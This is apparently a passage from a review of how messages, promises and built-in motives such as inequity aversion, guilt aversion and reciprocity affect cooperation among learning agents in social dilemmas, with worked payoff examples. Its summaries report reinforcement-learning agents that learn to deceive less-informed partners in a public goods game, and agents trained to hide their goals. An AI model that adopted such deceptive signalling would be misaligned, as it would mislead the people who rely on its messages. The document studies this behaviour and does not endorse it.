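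The networks took turns proposing a split, and either could accept the other's latest proposal. If they reached a limit of between 4 and 10 turns without agreeing, both earned nothing. Cao and colleagues could open two channels between the networks. One showed each network the other's proposal, which was binding if accepted. The other carried strings of symbols with no built-in meaning. When only the symbol channel was open, a network couldn't see the split it was accepting.

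Selfish networks maximised their own reward, and prosocial networks maximised the sum of both rewards. The table gives their joint reward as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over 20 training runs.

| Channels | Selfish pair | Prosocial pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 95 |
| Symbols only | 75 | 99 |
| Symbols and visible proposals | 87 | 92 |

The symbols didn't help selfish pairs. Their messages mostly repeated a single symbol, and their hidden proposals claimed every item, so whichever player made the accepted proposal got everything. In prosocial pairs, the player that moved second used the symbols to reveal its values. A separate program that read the messages identified those values 81% of the time, compared with 25% for selfish pairs and 20% by chance. But prosocial pairs reached 95% without messages, so most of their advantage came from the shared reward.

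Cao and colleagues suspect that selfish networks failed partly because they had no memory of earlier games and so couldn't punish a partner whose proposals didn't match its messages. The results are also weak evidence about promises, because symbols were useful in this game mainly for revealing private values. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players' payoffs can be common knowledge, so players have only their moves to announce.

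Even prosocial learners may ignore messages if they have an easier source of information. When Cao and colleagues trained one network with a community of ten others, some selfish and some prosocial, a shared code emerged only when half the community was prosocial and the networks had no name tags. With name tags, a network could learn whom to trust without using the messages, which may be why no code emerged.

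#### Signals of need

In the Sir Philip Sidney game, one animal may signal that it is thirsty, and another, the donor, decides whether to give it water. The biologist John Maynard Smith designed the game to show how honest signals could be stable. In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) had pairs of Q-learners play it for 500 rounds, with 1,000 runs for each of three sets of payoffs. Under the best learning settings, the possible recipient's most common strategy in all three sets was not to signal, with shares between 46% and 83%. The donor usually kept the water if the two were too distantly related for giving to be worthwhile. Otherwise, its most common strategy was to give the water without waiting for a signal.

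This is weak evidence about announcements because signals in this game reduce the sender's chance of survival and each learner's reward includes a share of the other's payoff, so it isn't cheap talk between purely selfish players. The researchers also tested recipients that were either always thirsty or never thirsty. Because such a recipient's need never changes, the donor has nothing to learn from a signal, and the recipient then has no reason to risk sending one.

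### Messages in a public goods game

Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games*, studied messages in a game that is sometimes a dilemma. Each of two players has four coins and either puts them all in a pot or keeps them. The pot is multiplied by 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5, depending on the round, and the players share it equally. Both players do better by keeping their coins at 0.5 and by contributing at 2.5 or 3.5. Only 1.5 creates a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player ends with 6 coins if both contribute and 4 if neither does, while a lone contributor ends with 3 and the other player with 7.

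Some learners saw the factor exactly, and others saw it with a random error. In the mixed pairs, only the informed player could send messages. The table gives the percentage of moves that were contributions when the factor was 1.5.

| Pair | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Both informed | 2 | 32 |
| Both unsure | 20 | 54 |
| Both unsure, with a statistical model of the possible factors | 16 | 65 |
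| Mixed: informed player | 1 | 17 |
| Mixed: unsure player | 36 | 96 |

In the mixed pairs, the informed player learned to deceive the other. Its messages persuaded the unsure player to contribute almost every time, while the informed player usually kept its own coins. The same thing happened at a factor of 0.5, where a lone contributor gets back only one of its four coins. Messages there raised the unsure player's contributions from 17% to 95%. Giving the unsure player a statistical model of the possible factors offered some protection. At a factor of 1.5, a player with this model contributed 64% of the time with messages and 54% without. Orzan and colleagues found that the deceived player's moves depended heavily on the messages, while the sender's own moves did not match its messages. The journal version, *Learning in public goods games* (2025), also concludes that messages help when all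 players are equally unsure and enable deception when some are more unsure than others.

Orzan and colleagues trained their learners to send varied messages and to respond to the messages they received, as well as to seek reward. A player trained to respond to messages will sometimes do so when it would earn more by ignoring them. The rise from 2% to 32% between informed players therefore may not show that cheap talk can work in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma when learners seek reward alone.

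Results from games with three informed players support this suspicion. At a factor of 3.5, contributing is the best move whatever the others do, yet players contributed only 33% of the time with messages, compared with 95% without them. The message channel or the extra training seems to have made the learners worse at finding the best move, which could also explain some of the extra cooperation in the dilemma.

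### New signals and forgetting

*Cheap talk, reinforcement learning, and the emergence of cooperation* (Alexander, 2015) gives the clearest case of messages leading ordinary reward-seeking learners to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The players sit on a network, such as a ring or a grid, and play only with their neighbours. Under their learning rule, named after the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev, each player keeps a weight for each move, picks a move with a probability proportional to its weight, and then adds the payoff to that move's weight. For example, if both weights start at 10 and a player earns 5 by defecting, its chance of defecting next time rises from 50% to 60%.

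Without messages, these learners end up defecting. Alexander then added signals in three steps:

1. Each player chooses a signal to send, again in proportion to its weights. One further option, whose weight is always 1, is to invent a new signal.
2. The player keeps separate move weights for each signal it has received from others. For a signal it has never received before, cooperation and defection both start at 1.
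3. After the game, the player adds its payoff to the weight of the signal it sent and to the weight of the move it made in response to the signal it received.

Signals alone made almost no difference. In 100 simulations with five players on a ring, cooperation fell to about 5% after 10,000 rounds. Each set of move weights works like a separate learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each one learns to defect.

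When players also gradually forgot old payoffs, they still moved quickly to defection at first but later learned to cooperate. To model forgetting, Alexander multiplied the weights by 0.95 at the start of each round and deleted any signal whose weight fell below 0.01. He ran 1,000 simulations on each of four networks of 6 to 16 players and found the same shift to cooperation on all of them, although some took much longer than others. Players that forgot but had no signals soon settled on defection, so neither signals nor forgetting was enough alone.

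#### Why forgetting helps

Alexander attributes the result to several effects of forgetting, which are easiest to see with two players and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Forgetting keeps old habits from becoming permanent. A signal that always leads to mutual defection gains 1 point of weight per round and loses 5% of its total, so its weight can't rise above 20. The option to invent a signal keeps its weight of 1, so a player with one established signal still tries a new one about once in 21 rounds. Without forgetting, the old signal's weight would be around 10,000 after 10,000 rounds, and the player would hardly ever try anything else.

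New signals let the players start again. If two players exchange signals that neither has received before, each cooperates with probability one half, so both cooperate a quarter of the time. When they do, each player's weight on cooperating after that signal rises from 1 to 4, and its chance of cooperating the next time it receives the signal rises to 80%. The weights of older signals keep falling. A signal that always leads to mutual cooperation can reach a weight of 60, three times the limit for one that leads to mutual defection.

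Forgetting also makes it easier to change a response that a player hasn't used for a while. Suppose a player's weights after some signal are 1 for cooperating and 19 for defecting, and 60 rounds pass before it receives that signal again. Both weights have shrunk to about a twentieth of their old size, so its chance of cooperating is still 5%. But if it cooperates and earns 3, that chance rises to 78%, compared with only 17% without forgetting.

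This explanation leaves out exploitation. A player that defects against a cooperator earns 5 instead of 3, so its weight for defecting should grow faster. The victim may then learn to defect after the same signal, making that signal less valuable to both players until a newer one replaces it. Cooperation would then depend on a steady supply of signals that nobody has yet exploited.

The size of the effect of forgetting is also somewhat uncertain. Alexander gives payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the simulations without forgetting, but explains the results with forgetting using payoffs of 1 for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation. If the simulations themselves used different payoffs, forgetting may not be the only reason their results differ.

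Alexander considers the invention of new signals essential, and an announcement stage with a fixed pair of messages, such as "I will cooperate" and "I will defect", would not allow it. The players could also keep signalling until the end of every simulation. The same learners defected when they had no signals, so their cooperation might well have faded if the signals had stopped.

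## Which built-in motives make announcements work

Alexander's learners used signals without any added reward, but only because they forgot old payoffs and could invent new signals. A designer can also change what the agents find rewarding by giving them an intrinsic motivation.

Announcements can fail for two reasons, and each needs a different built-in motive to fix it. The agents may never start using the channel, in which case a reward for sending informative messages, or for acting on them, can get them started. Or they may understand each other perfectly and still prefer to defect, in which case only changing what they want will help.

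### Rewards for informative messages

#### Influence over other agents

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for changing what others do. When the agent sends messages, its influence on one receiver is

influence = Σ p(move | message) × log [ p(move | message) / p(move) ]

The sum runs over the receiver's possible moves. p(move) is the receiver's average behaviour across all the messages the sender might have sent, weighted by how often the sender uses each. The sender learns from α × game reward + β × influence, where influence is summed over all other agents.

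Suppose a receiver cooperates 80% of the time after symbol X and 20% after symbol Y, and the sender uses both equally often. The sender then gets an average influence reward of 0.28 bits per message. If the receiver ignores the messages, the reward is zero.

Jaques and colleagues tested this reward on groups of five neural networks in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents clean a river, and agents can't pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so picking too many ruins the orchard. The table shows the whole group's final reward and scores from an earlier study of inequity aversion.

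| Learners | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward only, no messages | 89 | 485 |
| Influence reward for moves, no messages | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence reward for messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence reward for moves, estimated with a model of the other agents | 392 | 588 |
| Inequity aversion, no messages | 275 | 750 |

The agents in the first row had no channel, so the right comparison for messages is with agents that had the channel but learned their messages from the game reward alone. Jaques and colleagues trained such agents too. They earned significantly less than agents trained with the influence reward for most of training, and receivers showed almost no sign of coordinating their moves with the messages. The influence reward therefore made the channel useful. In Cleanup, the best value of α was 0, so the message output learned from influence alone. Senders also came to pair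 particular symbols with particular actions of their own, which makes the messages somewhat like announcements.

However, agents that gained influence through their visible moves did slightly better in both games than agents that gained it through messages, so the channel was not essential. In one Cleanup run, an agent moved only when it was going for an apple, so others could tell from its movement that an apple had appeared outside their view.

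Jaques and colleagues argue that a message must help the receiver to influence it, because the receiver's moves earn it only the game reward. Agents that were influenced more did earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But these correlations are across 100 combinations of settings and random starts, and good settings may have raised both influence and reward. Jaques and colleagues add that honesty may depend on repeated interaction, in which a liar loses its influence over time.

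In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the influence reward has little effect, because no message can influence a receiver that has learned to always defect.

The stag hunt with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 is more promising, but there the influence reward has the drawback of favouring variety. A promise that never changes has no influence by this measure, because the receiver's behaviour after it is the same as its average behaviour. Suppose two learners already share an honest code, and β is 1 point per bit. A sender that always announces cooperation, and cooperates, earns 4 points a round and no bonus. If it instead announces defection, and defects, in one round out of nine, its average game reward falls to 3.67, but the bonus adds 0.50, for a total of 4.17. A designer might therefore use the influence reward to start communication and then reduce the reward.

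#### Signalling and listening

The influence reward can also fail to start communication, because a sender can't learn to influence a receiver that ignores it. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each side its own reason to begin. They turn the ideas of positive signalling and positive listening, which Lowe and colleagues used as measurements, into training objectives:

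signalling bonus = λ × H(message) − (H(message | situation) − target)²

listening bonus = Σ | p(move | situation, messages) − p(move | situation) |

H is entropy, the uncertainty about which message the sender will choose, and λ is a weight. The signalling bonus is highest if the sender uses all its symbols about equally overall but is fairly predictable in any one situation. Eccles and colleagues usually set the target entropy for a single situation at about half the maximum, because demanding complete predictability made learning unstable. With two symbols, that means choosing one of them about 89% of the time in a given situation. The listening bonus measures how much messages change the receiver's behaviour. If the receiver cooperates 80% of the time after X and would otherwise cooperate 50% of the time, the probability of each of its two moves changes by 0.3, so the bonus is 0.6.

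In the first test, a sender and a receiver each saw a different handwritten digit. The sender chose one of 20 symbols, and the receiver then named the sum of the two digits. Both earned 1 point if the answer was right. In the second test, one agent could find treasure in a set of tunnels but never reach it, while the other could reach it but not easily find it. The table gives the percentage of 50 training runs in which agents beat the best score possible without communication, or the best score from 50 runs without it.

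| Added bonus | Sum of digits | Treasure hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 28 |
| Signalling | 98 | 84 |
| Listening | 88 | 64 |
| Both | 100 | 94 |

The social-influence reward failed in all 50 digit runs and did not significantly improve results in the treasure hunt. Eccles and colleagues explain that the messages that most influence a given receiver may have nothing to do with what the sender sees. In the digit test, the signalling bonus first made the messages useful to the receiver, and the sender then had a reason to improve them. With the listening bonus, the order was reversed.

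In both tests the agents always shared the same reward, so they had no reason to lie. Eccles and colleagues warn that where interests conflict, both biases could make an agent easier to exploit, although they expect the danger to be limited if the biases mainly serve to get communication started. Deception did arise in Orzan and colleagues' public goods game, where the learners had similar biases, so the concern is reasonable. The risk also depends on which agent gets the bonus, because a receiver rewarded for listening gains by responding even to false messages, whereas rewarding the sender for influence leaves the receiver free to ignore a liar.

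#### Revealing or hiding a goal

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, reward an agent for making its goal easy or hard to guess. The agent learns from

total reward = game reward + β × I(action; goal | state)

The last term is the mutual information between the agent's action and its goal, which measures how much an observer who knows the current state would learn about the goal by seeing the action. The agent learns to reveal its goal if β is positive and to hide it if β is negative. Training doesn't require a partner, because the formula involves only the agent's own behaviour.

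In the first test, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid had to reach the top left or top right corner, depending on the episode. Agents that learned to reveal the goal moved towards the correct side at once, while those that learned to hide it went straight up and turned only when they had to. Strouse and colleagues then trained a second agent, which had to infer the goal by watching the first. It took about 30% longer when the first agent hid its goal than when it revealed it. In a second game, agents rewarded for hiding their goal learned, in about half of the training runs, to fetch a distant master key that opened both doors, giving up some reward to make their goal harder to infer.

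These agents communicated through movement, had no message channel and faced no social dilemma. But the same formula could apply to announcements, with the message in place of the action and the planned move in place of the goal. In the stag hunt, this would weaken Aumann's objection that even a player who plans to defect will promise to cooperate. Suppose a sender plans to cooperate in half of the rounds and the receiver believes its messages. The sender averages 3.5 points if it always announces cooperation and 2.5 if it is always honest. Honest messages carry 1 bit per round and the constant promise carries none, so honesty is better for the sender if β exceeds 1 point per bit.

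None of these rewards removes the reason to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that agents rewarded directly for communicating may collect that intrinsic reward by exchanging arbitrary messages without doing anything useful together.

### Motives that change what an agent wants

Three simple motives show how changing the agents' preferences can allow announcements to work. Each column of the table gives the reward the agent learns from in the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0.

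| Agent's move, other's move | Game points | Weight w on the other's payoff | Dislike b of being ahead | Cost k of breaking a promise to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 + 3w | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 5w | 0 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 5 | 5 − 5b | 5 − k |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 + w | 1 | 1 − k |

#### Caring about the other's payoff

Suppose each agent adds w times the other's points to its own. Against a defector, cooperating is better if 5w is more than 1 + w, which means w above 1/4. Against a cooperator, it is better if 3 + 3w is more than 5, which means w above 2/3. This gives three ranges:

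- **Below 1/4**, defecting is still better whatever the other does. The dilemma remains, and promises fail as before.
- **Between 1/4 and 2/3**, the best reply is to do the opposite of the other player.
- **From 2/3 upwards**, cooperating is at least as good whatever the other does, so there is nothing for an announcement to settle.

Agents in the middle range are playing chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way. A promise to cooperate is still not self-committing, because a speaker whose promise is believed would rather defect. The credible announcement is "I will defect", and a listener who believes it will cooperate.

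Public announcements can therefore settle who gives way, but they don't produce steady mutual cooperation. At w = 0.5, for example, one stable outcome has each player cooperating at random two-thirds of the time. Each earns 3.83 on average, counting its concern for the other. If they take turns defecting and announce whose turn it is, they average 3.75. A trusted mediator could do better by privately telling each player what to do, recommending mutual cooperation half the time and each of the two outcomes with a single defector a quarter of the time. A player told to cooperate would then think it 2/3 likely that the other had received the same advice, which is just low enough to make obeying worthwhile. Cooperation rises to 75% and each player's average to 4.13. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) also calculates the value of a mediator in chicken, and treats it as a bound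 on what any learned protocol can achieve unless the rewards change.

Jaques and colleagues found that learners with this motive could also reach lopsided outcomes. The researchers trained agents on their own reward plus a weight times the sum of everyone else's. The best weight was 0.85 in both games, and the groups earned more than agents without the motive. But in every Cleanup run where the group earned more than 20 points, at least one agent earned nothing or less. A group can therefore earn a high total while some agents do the cleaning and others eat the apples. This resembles chicken only loosely, because Cleanup is much more complex than a two-move game.

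#### Disliking being ahead

In a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, people dislike unequal outcomes and may dislike being ahead more or less than being behind. Let b be the loss for each point someone is ahead and a the loss for each point they are behind. The table above sets a to 0.

An agent with this motive gets 5 − 5b points for exploiting a cooperator. When b is 0.4, that equals the 3 points it gets for cooperating, and above 0.4 cooperating is better. Against a defector, it still gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, so mutual defection also remains stable. The agents now face a stag hunt, and talk can help them reach the better outcome.

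How much confidence an agent needs before it cooperates depends on both dislikes. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating is better when

p > (1 + 5a) / (5a + 5b − 1)

With b at 0.5 and a at 0, the agent needs to be more than 2/3 sure that the other will cooperate before it cooperates. If a is also 0.5, the threshold rises to the 87.5% given earlier, because a dislike of being behind makes being exploited worse but doesn't affect the reward for exploiting a cooperator.

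Whether a promise is believable depends only on b. An agent that plans to defect earns 5 − 5b if the other believes its false promise and 1 if the other defects. When b is above 0.8, lying no longer benefits the agent, so a promise to cooperate becomes self-signalling as well as self-committing, and Aumann's objection disappears. However, with b at 0.8 and a at 0, an agent only needs to be more than 1/3 sure that the other will cooperate, so a pair that starts out cooperating half the time would do well without talk. If a and b are both 0.8, the required confidence is 71%, so the promise is needed as well as believable.

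Players still fear being exploited when they can talk. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) explains its experiments with people using a model in which communication reduces uncertainty about the other player but doesn't eliminate it. In this model, cooperation is higher overall when players can talk, but the sucker's payoff still affects it. A dislike of being behind lowers that payoff from 0 to −5a, so it could still discourage cooperation between learners that make promises.

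#### Disliking breaking a promise

The third motive affects only agents that have made a promise. An agent that has promised to cooperate loses k points if it defects. Against a cooperator, it earns 5 − k by breaking its promise and 3 by keeping it, so it keeps the promise when k is at least 2. Against a defector, it earns 1 − k by breaking its promise and 0 by keeping it, so it keeps the promise when k is at least 1. An agent with k at 2 or more therefore keeps its promise even if its partner has promised nothing and plans to exploit it. This gives each agent a reason to stay silent and let the other promise, which moves the dilemma to the message stage, as the section on binding commitments explains.

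A penalty of k that applies only when an agent breaks its promise and its partner cooperates avoids this problem. The agent can safely promise, see whether its partner promises too, and defect if not. If both have promised, defecting against a cooperator earns 5 − k and mutual defection earns 1, so they face a stag hunt when k is above 2. Each then does better by cooperating if it thinks the other will cooperate with a probability above 1/(k − 1), which is 50% when k is 3. When k is 4 or more, an agent that plans to defect no longer gains from being believed.

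With this dislike of breaking promises, agents in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma have a stable way to cooperate: both promise, and each cooperates only if both have promised. This requires both messages and the motive, because agents who can't send messages have no promises to break, and promises are cheap talk if agents don't mind breaking them. Other motives can support cooperation without announcements. A dislike of being ahead can do so, and a large enough weight on the other agent's payoff makes cooperation the best move. If an experiment found that messages helped only agents with a dislike of breaking promises, the result would be easy to interpret, since that motive can't produce cooperation without messages.

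### Guilt and promise-keeping in people

People seem to have such motives, but it is less clear exactly what they dislike. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, studied a trust game, in which one player can trust a second, who may repay the trust or exploit it. They recorded messages, choices and what players expected of each other. Promises were associated with more trustworthy behaviour, and the evidence fitted a theory of guilt aversion, in which people try to live up to what they think others expect of them.

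In a simple version of the theory, an agent that defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma feels guilt equal to g times the amount by which its partner's payoff falls short of what the partner expected. A partner who cooperates, and thinks the agent will too with probability q, expects 3q points. If the agent defects, the partner gets 0, so the agent's guilt is 3gq. Exploiting a cooperator gains the agent 2 points, so guilt prevents it when 3gq is at least 2. If g is 1 and the agent thinks q is 50%, its guilt is only 1.5 points and it defects. If a promise raises its estimate of q to 90%, its guilt is 2.7 points and it cooperates.

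Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, tested whether people keep promises because of the expectations they raise. After people had exchanged messages, some got a new partner whose expectations might have been raised by someone else's promise. Vanberg concluded that changed expectations can't account for the effect of promises and that people prefer to keep their word for its own sake. But people may feel guilty only about expectations they raised themselves, and changing partners would remove that guilt as well as their own promise to the partner. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a general wish to meet everyone's expectations, but weaker evidence that expectations play no part.

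The form of the promise may also matter. In *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), people playing a similar trust game could send only a ready-made promise or nothing. They behaved much like people who could send no messages, whereas free-form messages had worked far better. Charness and Dufwenberg interpret their evidence as mainly supporting guilt aversion, since a ready-made promise may do little to change what the other player expects. A bare statement of the intended move did have a large effect in Charness's earlier stag hunt, but there the speaker also gained by keeping their word. An announcement stage with two fixed symbols is closer to the ready-made promise, so results from people who could write freely may not carry over to it.

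The two explanations would require different learners. An agent that dislikes breaking promises needs only a record of its own messages and moves. A guilt-averse agent also needs an estimate of what its partner expects, and that estimate would have to change when the agent sends a promise. Guilt-averse agents could therefore lose their reason to keep promises as their partners stop believing them, while a fixed dislike of breaking promises would not weaken in this way.

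### Tests with learners

#### Inequity aversion

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) tested both kinds of dislike in Cleanup and Harvest, without messages. In the two-move game, a dislike of being behind can't turn mutual defection into cooperation and only makes cooperation riskier. But agents in Cleanup and Harvest can fine each other, and those that disliked being behind punished defection when it happened. Even a few such agents could bring about cooperation, while a dislike of being ahead worked only if enough agents had it. With five agents that disliked being ahead, two consistently cleaned the river and the group earned a large reward.

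Dislike of being ahead worked particularly well in public goods games such as Cleanup, and dislike of being behind in shared-resource games such as Harvest. When the researchers delayed the intrinsic reward, its benefit disappeared, which suggests that the motive helped agents connect a selfish action with harm that would otherwise show up much later. A motive can therefore do more than change the payoffs of a single round, so the thresholds above don't apply directly to longer games.

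#### Reciprocity

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, built an agent called the Reciprocator, which gains reward by returning good for good and harm for harm. It also has no message channel. It measures one agent's influence on another as the difference between the return the other can expect after the agent's actual move and the return it could expect on average, given how the agent usually behaves. It keeps a running balance:

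new balance = old balance + other's influence on the Reciprocator − Reciprocator's influence on the other

reciprocal reward = old balance × Reciprocator's influence on the other

This example uses the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, ignores later rounds, and assumes both players usually cooperate half the time. In round 1, the other player cooperates and the Reciprocator defects. The Reciprocator gets 5 instead of the 3 it would average by defecting, so the other player's influence on it is +2. The other player gets 0 instead of the 1.5 it would average by cooperating, so the Reciprocator's influence on it is −1.5. The balance is now 3.5 in the other player's favour. If the other player cooperates again in round 2, the Reciprocator earns a bonus of 5.25 by cooperating and loses 5.25 by defecting. With the game's payoffs added, cooperation is worth 8.25 and defection −0.25.

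Zhou and colleagues tested the Reciprocator in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. Two ordinary learners scored −1.98 each. When a Reciprocator played an ordinary learner, they scored −1.03 and −1.06. The ordinary learner had no added motive and learned to cooperate because the Reciprocator made it worthwhile. In Coins, where each player can collect its own coins or take the other player's, which lowers the other player's score, two Reciprocators also learned to leave each other's coins alone.

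Cooperation was not always steady. In some simulations, the ordinary learner came to cooperate so predictably that its moves no longer differed from its average. The Reciprocator then stopped crediting it for cooperating and began to exploit it. The ordinary learner started defecting, which made its moves influential again, and the Reciprocator returned to cooperation. The influence reward has the same weakness with constant promises, since both rewards measure departures from usual behaviour.

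#### Introspection and reputation

Like an announcement, a reputation gives an agent information about its partner before the agent moves, but it records past behaviour rather than stating an intention. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* combined public reputations with the introspective reward described earlier, in which an agent also learns from what it would earn against a copy of itself. Ten Q-learners met in random pairs, and each could give up 1 point to give its partner 5. Each agent's reputation was a label of 0 or 1. A central rule gave a label of 1 to agents that cooperated with partners labelled 1 or defected against partners labelled 0.

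Without the introspective reward, the learners mostly defected and ignored the labels. With it, cooperation rose to as much as 75%. It went no higher partly because some agents learned to cooperate with partners labelled 1 and others with partners labelled 0. The researchers then made 5% of the population fixed agents that always cooperated with label 1 and defected against label 0. Together with the introspective reward, this raised cooperation to at least 90%.

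When the agents also had to learn how to assign the labels, fixed agents were far less effective on their own. Making half the population fixed agents produced only 30% cooperation among the learners, but adding the introspective reward raised this to 80%. The reward made agents more willing to cooperate, and the fixed agents gave the labels a shared meaning. Learners with new message symbols also need to develop a shared meaning for them, so a built-in motive alone may not be enough to make their announcements work.

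### Varying the motive and the information together

*Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* made the four-way comparison described earlier, which is needed to test a motive and a channel together, but used reputations instead of messages. Ten neural-network learners played Orzan and colleagues' public goods game in pairs, unsure how much the pot would be multiplied. The table shows the percentage of moves that were contributions when the true multiplier was 1.5, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma.

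| | No reputations | Reputations |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 16 | 33 |
| With reward from self-play | 45 | 49 |

Reputations raised contributions by 17 percentage points among agents that learned only from the game. Among agents with the added motive, reputations raised contributions by 4 points, which is small compared with the differences between runs. So the motive didn't make reputations more useful and may have made them less useful. This is expected from the payoffs, because the self-play reward had 90% of the weight. At that weight, contributing is the better move whatever the partner does, so an agent doesn't need to know its partner's reputation. The motive also raised contributions from 9% to 31% when the factor was 0.5, although contributing then makes both players worse off.

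The result might be different for a motive that creates a stag hunt, where each agent's best move depends on what it expects from the other. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) studied a related problem with software agents that manage household appliances. When the agents learned from their own costs alone, they tended towards the equilibrium that was worse for the group. When the researchers added a bonus based on publicly observable facts, such as whether an agent had cooperated and whether its costs were below average, the agents reached the best equilibrium for the group more often. This motive already helped the agents coordinate, as announcements are meant to do in a stag hunt, so messages would have had less room to improve the outcome.

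*Wanting to be Understood* (2025) comes closer to testing motives and communication together. In one task, an agent sees a random signal, +1 or −1, and earns reward if a second agent is in the matching half of a space. The second agent can't see the signal and earns no outside reward. Both can have intrinsic rewards for coordinating, and the researchers remove one part, a reward for being impressionable, to see whether the first agent can still get the second to move to the matching half. The design separates a wish to be understood from a readiness to be influenced, which experiments on announcements usually combine. But the second agent gives up nothing by helping, so the task has no temptation to defect.

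Jaques and colleagues' study makes most of the comparison in a real social dilemma. The influence reward helped agents that had a message channel, while the channel was of little use without the reward. The reward also worked without a channel, when it applied to moves instead of messages. The study is therefore good evidence that a motive can make learned messages useful, but weaker evidence that cooperation needed messages.

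### Does the motive assume the cooperation?

One objection is that a designer who gives agents a cooperative motive has assumed the result. Two agents that care enough about each other will cooperate, so it is no surprise that they also keep their promises.

The objection is correct for motives that remove the dilemma, such as a weight of at least 2/3 on the other learner's payoff, or a self-play reward with more than half the total weight.

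This objection is weaker against motives that create a stag hunt. Agents with b at 0.5 and a at 0 can still defect forever, and if they start out cooperating half the time, each does better by defecting. The motive makes cooperation stable but doesn't explain how the agents reach it. If otherwise identical agents cooperate with messages and defect without them, the messages explain the difference. But the motive is still part of the explanation, so such an experiment would not show that announcements work for agents that care only about game points.

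Zhou and colleagues answer the objection for two Reciprocators by saying that the reciprocal reward encourages an agent to shape its partner's behaviour, which may take the form of cooperation, but doesn't reward cooperation itself. Their experiment pairing a Reciprocator with an ordinary learner is a stronger reply, because the ordinary learner moved from defection to cooperation even though its reward was unchanged. Only one of the two agents therefore needed the built-in motive.

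The influence reward doesn't depend on the other agents' payoffs, so it doesn't assume cooperation. In a small test by Jaques and colleagues, one agent could free another from a box or keep eating apples. Agents with the influence reward opened the box in 88% of runs, and agents without it never did. But the reward measures only how much the other agent's behaviour changes, so an agent could also earn it by harming another, and cooperation isn't guaranteed. Zhou and colleagues make a similar criticism.

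The origin of the motive also matters. Experiments have found something like a dislike of breaking promises in people, so it is easier to accept as an explanation of human behaviour than of the behaviour of a program whose designer chose k. Wang and colleagues tried to avoid choosing motives by hand by simulating their evolution. The objection matters less to a designer who only wants agents to cooperate and needs to know whether a small motive plus a channel is enough where neither would be alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the selective promise cost, mutual cooperation would be stable with a k of just over 2, but at that level each agent would have to be almost certain that the other would keep its word.

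## How a temporary phase could have a lasting effect

When an announcement phase ends, the learners return to the same game and learning rule as before, so only what they have learned can be different. If ordinary learning has a single stable outcome, they drift back to it wherever the phase left them. If it has two, each has its own basin of attraction, the set of starting behaviours from which learning leads to it. A phase can then have a permanent effect by moving the learners from one basin to the other, because ordinary learning then leads them to the new basin's outcome and keeps them there.

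### Where the boundary lies

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can have two stable outcomes. Suppose each player chooses, for the whole game, either to defect in every round or to play tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. As before, a point next round is worth a fraction γ of a point now.

Two tit-for-tat players earn R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − γ) in total. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat earns T once and P from then on, which is worth T + γP/(1 − γ). Tit-for-tat is therefore at least as good a reply to tit-for-tat when

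R/(1 − γ) ≥ T + γP/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

If γ is lower, always defecting is the better choice against either strategy, so mutual defection is the only stable outcome. If γ is higher, the better choice depends on the partner's strategy. The table gives a player's total payoff at two values of γ.

| Own strategy, partner's strategy | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.6 |
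|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat | 15 | 7.5 |
| Tit-for-tat, always defect | 4 | 1.5 |
| Always defect, tit-for-tat | 9 | 6.5 |
| Always defect, always defect | 5 | 2.5 |

Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat with probability p. When γ is 0.8, tit-for-tat earns 4 + 11p on average and always defecting earns 5 + 4p, so tit-for-tat earns more when p is above 1/7. When γ is 0.6, the averages are 1.5 + 6p and 2.5 + 4p, and the threshold is 1/2. For these payoffs, the threshold is (1 − γ)/(3γ − 1), which falls from 1 at γ = 0.5 to 1/17 at γ = 0.9.

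Suppose two learners each play tit-for-tat in 5% of their games, always defect in the rest, and gradually shift towards whichever strategy earns more. With γ at 0.8, tit-for-tat earns them 4.55 and always defecting earns 5.2, so they move towards permanent defection. If an announcement phase raises the share of tit-for-tat to 30%, tit-for-tat earns 7.3 and always defecting earns 6.2, so the learners keep shifting towards tit-for-tat after the messages stop. With γ at 0.6, the same increase to 30% is not enough, because tit-for-tat earns 3.3 and always defecting earns 3.7, and the learners drift back towards defection.

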